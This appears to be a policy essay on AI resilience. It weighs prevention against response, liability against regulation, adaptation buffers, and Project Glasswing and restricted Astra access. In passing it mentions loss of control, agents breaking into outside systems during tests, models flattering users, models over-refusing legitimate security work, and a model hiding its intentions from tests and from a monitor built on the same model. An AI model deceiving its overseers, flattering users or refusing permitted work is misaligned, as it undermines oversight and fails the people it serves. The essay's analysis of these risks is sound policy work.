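| A faulty chatbot update on the developer's servers | Some users may already have acted on bad advice | Yes, with monitoring and a version to return to |
| Fraud using AI-written messages | Criminals may adapt faster than defences improve | Yes, if victims get help |
| Software flaws that AI finds | Small organisations patch slowly | Contested: usually yes, but less clearly for hospitals and other essential services |
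| Unfair decisions about jobs or benefits | The harm may be hard to see in individual cases | Only with regular checks, appeals and staff who can take over |
| Agents that break into outside systems during tests | Developers may not notice for weeks | Contested: the failures teach a lot, but the victims never agreed to the test |
| Large job losses in particular occupations | Those who lose may not share in the gains | Contested: depends on the speed of change and on support for workers |
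| Pupils learning less because they rely on AI | Visible late and hard to reverse | Contested: small trials are easier to justify than use in every school |
| Loss of public trust in recordings and elections | No reliable repair | Contested: people disagree about how much AI adds and whether trust would return |
| Mass surveillance and concentration of power | Those in power can block the repair | No, where the change could become permanent; contested how likely that is |
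| An AI-assisted attack on power or water supplies | May spread before anyone can respond | No for a widespread attack; contested for brief local failures |
| An AI-assisted pandemic | Unbounded, and perhaps not survivable | No; contested how much AI adds to the risk |
| Bounded loss of control | Containment may itself do great damage | No |
| Strict loss of control | Not survivable | No; contested whether the risk is real |

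## Combining response with prevention

Once a society has decided which harms it can tolerate, it still has to divide its money and effort between preventing them and preparing to respond. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Prevention mainly lowers the probability, p, and response mainly lowers the size of the loss, L. The expected loss is their product, pL.

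Suppose an attack on a country's payment system has a 10% chance of happening in any year and would cost $1,000 million.

| | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | $1,000 million | $100 million | None |
| Prevention halves the probability | 5% | $1,000 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Response halves the loss | 10% | $500 million | $50 million | $50 million |
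| Both | 5% | $500 million | $25 million | $75 million |

Both measures together save $75 million rather than $100 million, because prevention leaves fewer attacks for responders to deal with. Each measure therefore makes the other less valuable. If each costs $30 million a year, the country should pay for only one, since one alone brings a net gain of $20 million and both bring $15 million. If each costs $20 million, it should pay for both.

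AI developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention, such as testing models and limiting how people may use them. Mengesha thinks extra effort may now do more good if it goes into preparing a response, although he accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risk. His case is stronger if prevention gets more expensive the more of it is done. Once the country has halved the probability twice, to 2.5%, a third halving would save $12.5 million, and so would a first halving of the loss. Halving the loss is probably cheaper, because nobody has yet taken the easy steps, such as arranging backups. Nobody has measured these costs for AI, so although the example is a reason to look for cheap ways to respond, it doesn't prove that they exist.

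Irrecoverable harm is an exception. Responders cannot reduce a loss that nobody survives, so nearly all the effort has to go into prevention.

### When prevention helps responders

Some kinds of prevention make response more valuable. In the payment example, general preparations would halve the loss, saving $50 million. If a test revealed how a new AI model would carry out the attack, responders who knew what to expect might cut the loss by 80%, saving $80 million. The test is therefore worth $30 million, but only to a country that has responders to act on it.

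OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when it delayed its next model, Astra, after safety tests pointed to critical hacking abilities. Days later it gave vetted defenders a version of its existing model GPT-5.6 Sol that refused fewer requests, so that they could prepare for autonomous attacks. Many defenders had complained that AI models kept refusing legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Lessons from responding to failures can also improve prevention. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process only after GPT-4o had been released and had flattered users.

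Test results help only if they reach responders who have agreed on what to do. Developers' policies contain triggers, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" capability levels, but these mostly govern the developer's own actions. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for the same set of scenarios, listing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority in charge could then notice, for example, that two power companies were counting on the same repair crew. An organisation might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

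Companies have a reason to resist this, because a vague plan commits them to less. A filed plan is also weak evidence that anyone can carry it out, so regular drills would matter more than the filing.

### Rules beforehand, lawsuits afterwards

Response can weaken prevention if companies expect somebody else to pay for the damage. Governments can counter this by regulating companies before any harm occurs or by holding them liable afterwards. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four conditions for choosing between the two. The table applies these conditions to AI developers and software vendors.

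| Condition | Developers of frontier AI | Commercial software vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Usually the developer, which favours liability, though governments may know more about attackers | The vendor, which favours liability |
| Can the company pay for the harm? | Not for a catastrophe, which favours regulation | Often, but one flaw can hit thousands of customers at once |
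| Will victims sue? | Often not, if they cannot tell which model a criminal used, which favours regulation | Often not, if they cannot tell how an attacker got in or their contract limits claims |
| What does it cost to administer? | There are few developers, so a regulator can afford to inspect them | There are a great many products, so inspecting each one would be expensive, which favours liability |

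These conditions suggest strict rules for frontier developers on the worst harms, with liability for ordinary injuries. For software vendors, they suggest relying more on liability, plus a few simple duties such as issuing patches promptly. Neither approach suits volunteers. The PHP Foundation, for example, mainly needs more staff. It could not pay for the damage from a flaw that affected most of the world's websites, and complying with many rules would take time away from repairs.

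Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out how much these problems weaken liability. A company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as it spends more. If an accident would do harm h, society wants the company to minimise

x + p(x)h.

But if victims sue only with probability q, and the company has assets of only y, it minimises

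x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets.

Suppose an accident would cause $100 million in harm, and its probability is 1/(1 + x) if the company spends x million dollars on prevention. The total cost of prevention and expected harm is lowest when the company spends $9 million, which leaves a 10% chance of an accident. But if the company has only $50 million and victims sue half the time, it expects to pay only $25 million after an accident. It will then spend $4 million, which leaves a 20% chance.

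A regulator can require more spending, but in Shavell's model it cannot tell how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one standard for all of them. If half of the companies could do $100 million of harm and the other half $25 million, the best standard is about $6.9 million. That is too little for the more dangerous companies, which should spend $9 million, and too much for the rest, which should spend $4 million.

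Shavell found that using both regulation and liability is generally better than using one. The regulator can relax the standard a little if the fear of lawsuits is strong enough to make the more dangerous companies exceed it. But a company that would spend $4 million to avoid lawsuits has no reason to spend more because of them when the law already requires $6.9 million. An AI developer facing a possible catastrophe is in much the same position, since the damage could be far larger than everything it owns.

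### Adaptation buffers

Regulators can also use restrictions to give responders more time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* as the alternative to trying to permanently prevent dangerous models from spreading. She does agree that advanced AI could help terrorists carry out attacks that society cannot reliably stop.

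Toner's reason is that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any given level of ability gets cheaper. A government can therefore keep track of the best models by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but to stop everybody from getting a model that could help a beginner attack the power grid, it has to watch more and more people. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land would come under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

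Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. They might train the staff of water companies, build new defensive tools into common software, stockpile protective equipment or plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

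A society can lengthen the buffer by briefly delaying the spread of a capability, or by forecasting it earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to prepare, forecasters warn of the capability four months before it first appears, and it spreads eight months after that. The hospitals then have 12 months to prepare and remain exposed for six. Delaying wider release by two months cuts the exposure to four months if the hospitals keep preparing during the delay, but otherwise it only postpones the same attacks.

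Toner admits that the buffer could be too short. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or several threats might arrive at once. She limits her argument to misuse and is much less confident that buffers would help against loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

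### Project Glasswing

Anthropic combined response with prevention in its handling of Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 the company said it would not make the model generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any person. It had already found flaws that decades of human review had missed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a programme to give defenders a head start.

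Project Glasswing's twelve launch members included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organisations*). Essential services therefore largely joined two months after the big technology companies.

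It was sensible to begin with companies whose patches protect billions of other people. Between April and July, members found at least 129,000 verified flaws, and Anthropic's own search of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that over 9,300 patches had been released by October, roughly one for every 14 flaws. One patch can repair several flaws, so the share repaired may be higher. The members' figures come from only 33 organisations, and outsiders cannot check most of those figures.

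Open-source projects fared worse. Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that experts had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos rated as serious. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were as serious as Mythos had rated them. Maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs.

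The gap between findings and fixes then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws, which listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes on 2 November. Since early September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also reported the count. Its headline is fair to the open-source work but not to the whole project, because it leaves out what members fixed in their own code.

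The ledger also undercounts repairs, since VulnCheck credits Anthropic with about twice as many CVEs as the ledger lists fixes. Dividing the 217 fixes by the 37,966 findings doesn't give a true repair rate either, because many findings are duplicates or still need checking. Even so, repair was falling further behind discovery.

Companies that owned their code moved much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, they used it with a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed the difference to companies repairing their own software, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic's opt-in scanning service for open-source projects, launched in October, leaves more of the checking to volunteers. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the service's first 34 published reports, confirmed six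 as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine.

Anthropic reorganised the scheme in October into three levels of access. Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of finding flaws can apply to do defensive work. Only organisations can apply to carry out authorised attacks, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet those that test systems such as power grids. Access is much broader than under the April list. But a foreign electricity company may now need US government approval to test its own grid with the best tools, and a small clinic has nobody who could use them. The clinic benefits only when a supplier finds and fixes a flaw and somebody installs the patch.

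### Restricted access to Astra

OpenAI restricted one use of its Astra model rather than the whole model. Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. On 1 September, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release Astra soon but limit its strongest cyber features to a small group. According to Fortune (2026), this group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

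Unlike withholding the model, this approach lets everyone else use it for other work. But it relies on safeguards that hold up when attackers try to use the model for hacking. Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for such a model yet. If that was still true in September, OpenAI's buffer was more fragile than Anthropic's, because a single reliable jailbreak could end it.

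OpenAI declined to name the organisations in the group, so outsiders cannot tell what they have fixed or whether they are the ones that most need help. It also committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak tools over six months for smaller defenders: local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. That is ten times Anthropic's original offer of credits. However, subsidised access doesn't pay for engineers' time, which Glasswing's open-source results suggest is the main shortage.

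### How long the buffer lasts

The buffer ends once people who want to do harm can get a similar model. Developers cannot control who uses an open-weight model, so the buffer can last only about as long as the best open-weight models lag behind the best models overall.

Estimates of the lag vary, partly because they measure different things. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute put the gap between frontier and publicly available abilities at a few months at most. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it expected abilities like Mythos's to become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. Toner had written that it often takes a couple of years before a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a powerful home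 computer.

None of these is a measurement of how well open-weight models hack. An open model that is a few months behind on general tests could be further behind, or closer, at finding flaws. By Anthropic's estimate, the buffer for Mythos's abilities would end between December 2026 and June 2027. Part of it had gone by August, when researchers were finding critical PHP flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI. However, OpenAI could still control who used that model and how.

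A buffer of six months is long enough for some repairs. PHP's developers took ten weeks to write their patches, and Synack's customers took an average of 38 days to install one, or about three and a half months in total. Six months is too short for a hospital that has to replace old equipment, or for rules that need legislation. Even without legislation, the new American policy on DNA screening takes 11 months to come into full effect. A short delay is therefore most useful when a remedy already exists and people mainly need time to apply it.

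### Resilience first, or a slower frontier?

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude from the short lag that resilience should come first, which fits their wider case against nonproliferation. They argue that governments would have to restrict open-weight models, and even paid access to hosted ones, to stretch the lag from a few months to years. They accept that restricted access might help in the short run, and they call Glasswing important but insufficient.

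In practice, Kapoor and Narayanan's position is close to Toner's. She would welcome a delay of months or a year or two but oppose a permanent ban. She gives delay a larger role than they do, and Glasswing is evidence for her view, because Mozilla and others used the head start to fix hundreds of flaws before most attackers had a comparable model. The unrepaired open-source flaws are evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's view, since a head start does little for people who lack the staff to use it.

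Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the development of frontier AI itself. According to the news agency ANI, his September 2026 essay, We Must Pace the Frontier, proposed placing independent evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Neither commitment limits how fast a company may develop models. Companies had paused some work after incidents that year, but a pause while one company repairs its controls is much narrower than an agreed pace for every company.

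Buffers such as restricting who may use Mythos do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control. Slowing frontier development gives researchers more time to understand such models before anyone builds a stronger one, but it also delays the benefits, and it is difficult to get rivals to agree to it.

Slowing only the leaders could also shrink the buffer. If the leading companies release a new generation every 12 months instead of every six, and open-weight developers keep their old pace, the followers will catch up. Each new capability would arrive later but spread sooner after arriving. The effect would be smaller if followers learn mainly by copying the leaders, because they would slow down too. Anyone who proposes a slower pace needs to say whom it would cover. Toner thinks controls on advanced chips could help here, since the largest clusters need hundreds of thousands of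 these chips, though the controls could not stop somebody from running eight in a basement.

### Layered defence

Bengio and colleagues treat resilience as one of several layers, alongside safeguards in the model and developers' risk management. They make no specific policy recommendations, but they say the aim is to avoid depending on any single measure. For example, if three independent layers each stop 80% of attacks, only 0.8% get through all three.

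In the payment example, each measure made the other less valuable, but the case for using both is stronger when nobody is sure that a measure works. Suppose a safeguard should cut the probability of the attack from 10% to 1%, but has a one in five chance of doing nothing. The average probability is then 2.8%, and a response that halves the loss saves an average of $14 million, compared with $5 million if the safeguard were reliable. Tests of AI safeguards are often inconclusive, which is a good reason to prepare a response even when a safeguard appears strong.

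Layers of protection help less when the same fault defeats several of them. A model that hides its intentions from its developer's tests may also hide them from a monitor built on the same model. Recovery can also stall because of a problem that nobody's plan covered. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept staff from getting to work. A hospital that can restore its records within a day may still be unable to treat patients if the pharmacy's system is down.

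### Is resilience an excuse for doing nothing?

A company that dislikes regulation can praise resilience, knowing that somebody else would have to pay for it. Toner makes a similar complaint about advocates of open models who show that restrictions would fail but don't address the danger that remains. The charge is often a fair criticism of what governments have done. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the policy response on resilience underwhelming, and they note that by May 2026 the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on widely supported measures such as transparency rules and audits.

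They think part of the reason is that resilience needs many decision-makers to cooperate. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to share information, and thousands of hospitals and towns have to change how they work. An order to a few AI companies is much simpler, and it puts the burden on the firms that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose harsher controls, and they warn that governments which neglect resilience will eventually have to impose them.

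Mengesha's explanation is that a company pays the whole cost of delaying a release or keeping staff ready for emergencies, while everybody shares the benefit. Most companies will therefore do too little and hope that others do more. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage of resilience that it imposes no costs on AI companies. On Shavell's reasoning this is a weakness, because a developer that pays for none of the hospitals' extra protection has too little reason to limit the danger that made it necessary.

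Funding for resilience has grown, but the total is hard to estimate. Bengio and colleagues list seed grants totalling up to £4 million from the UK's AI Security Institute, a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, and a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation. They describe these investments as small compared with spending on AI itself, such as the $500 billion pledged over four years for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The foundation's pledge also covers other causes, so the total depends almost entirely on how much of that pledge goes to resilience. Governments could also encourage private spending through tax credits, promises to buy defensive products that don't exist yet, or liability and insurance rules that make careless companies pay more.

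*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, appeals to national self-interest instead. Jackson expects AI accidents to become normal, so a country's success will depend on its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents. For example, one country might gain $100 billion a year from AI and lose $40 billion to accidents, while another starts two years later with the same gains but loses only $10 billion. The second country would catch up six years after the first one started, and lead from then on. The argument assumes that the late starter can shield itself from other countries' accidents, and that no accident is bad enough to end the contest. If both assumptions hold, a government that cares mostly about winning has a reason to pay for resilience.

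The Glasswing figures suggest a way to tell a real programme from an excuse. A company or government that restricts a model to gain time could publish what it plans to fix, who will do the work and how much of it is finished. It could then end the restriction when most exposed systems have the patch or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. Defenders would have a deadline, and the public could see whether they were meeting it. No one could use the restriction as a permanent ban or the promise of resilience as a reason to wait.
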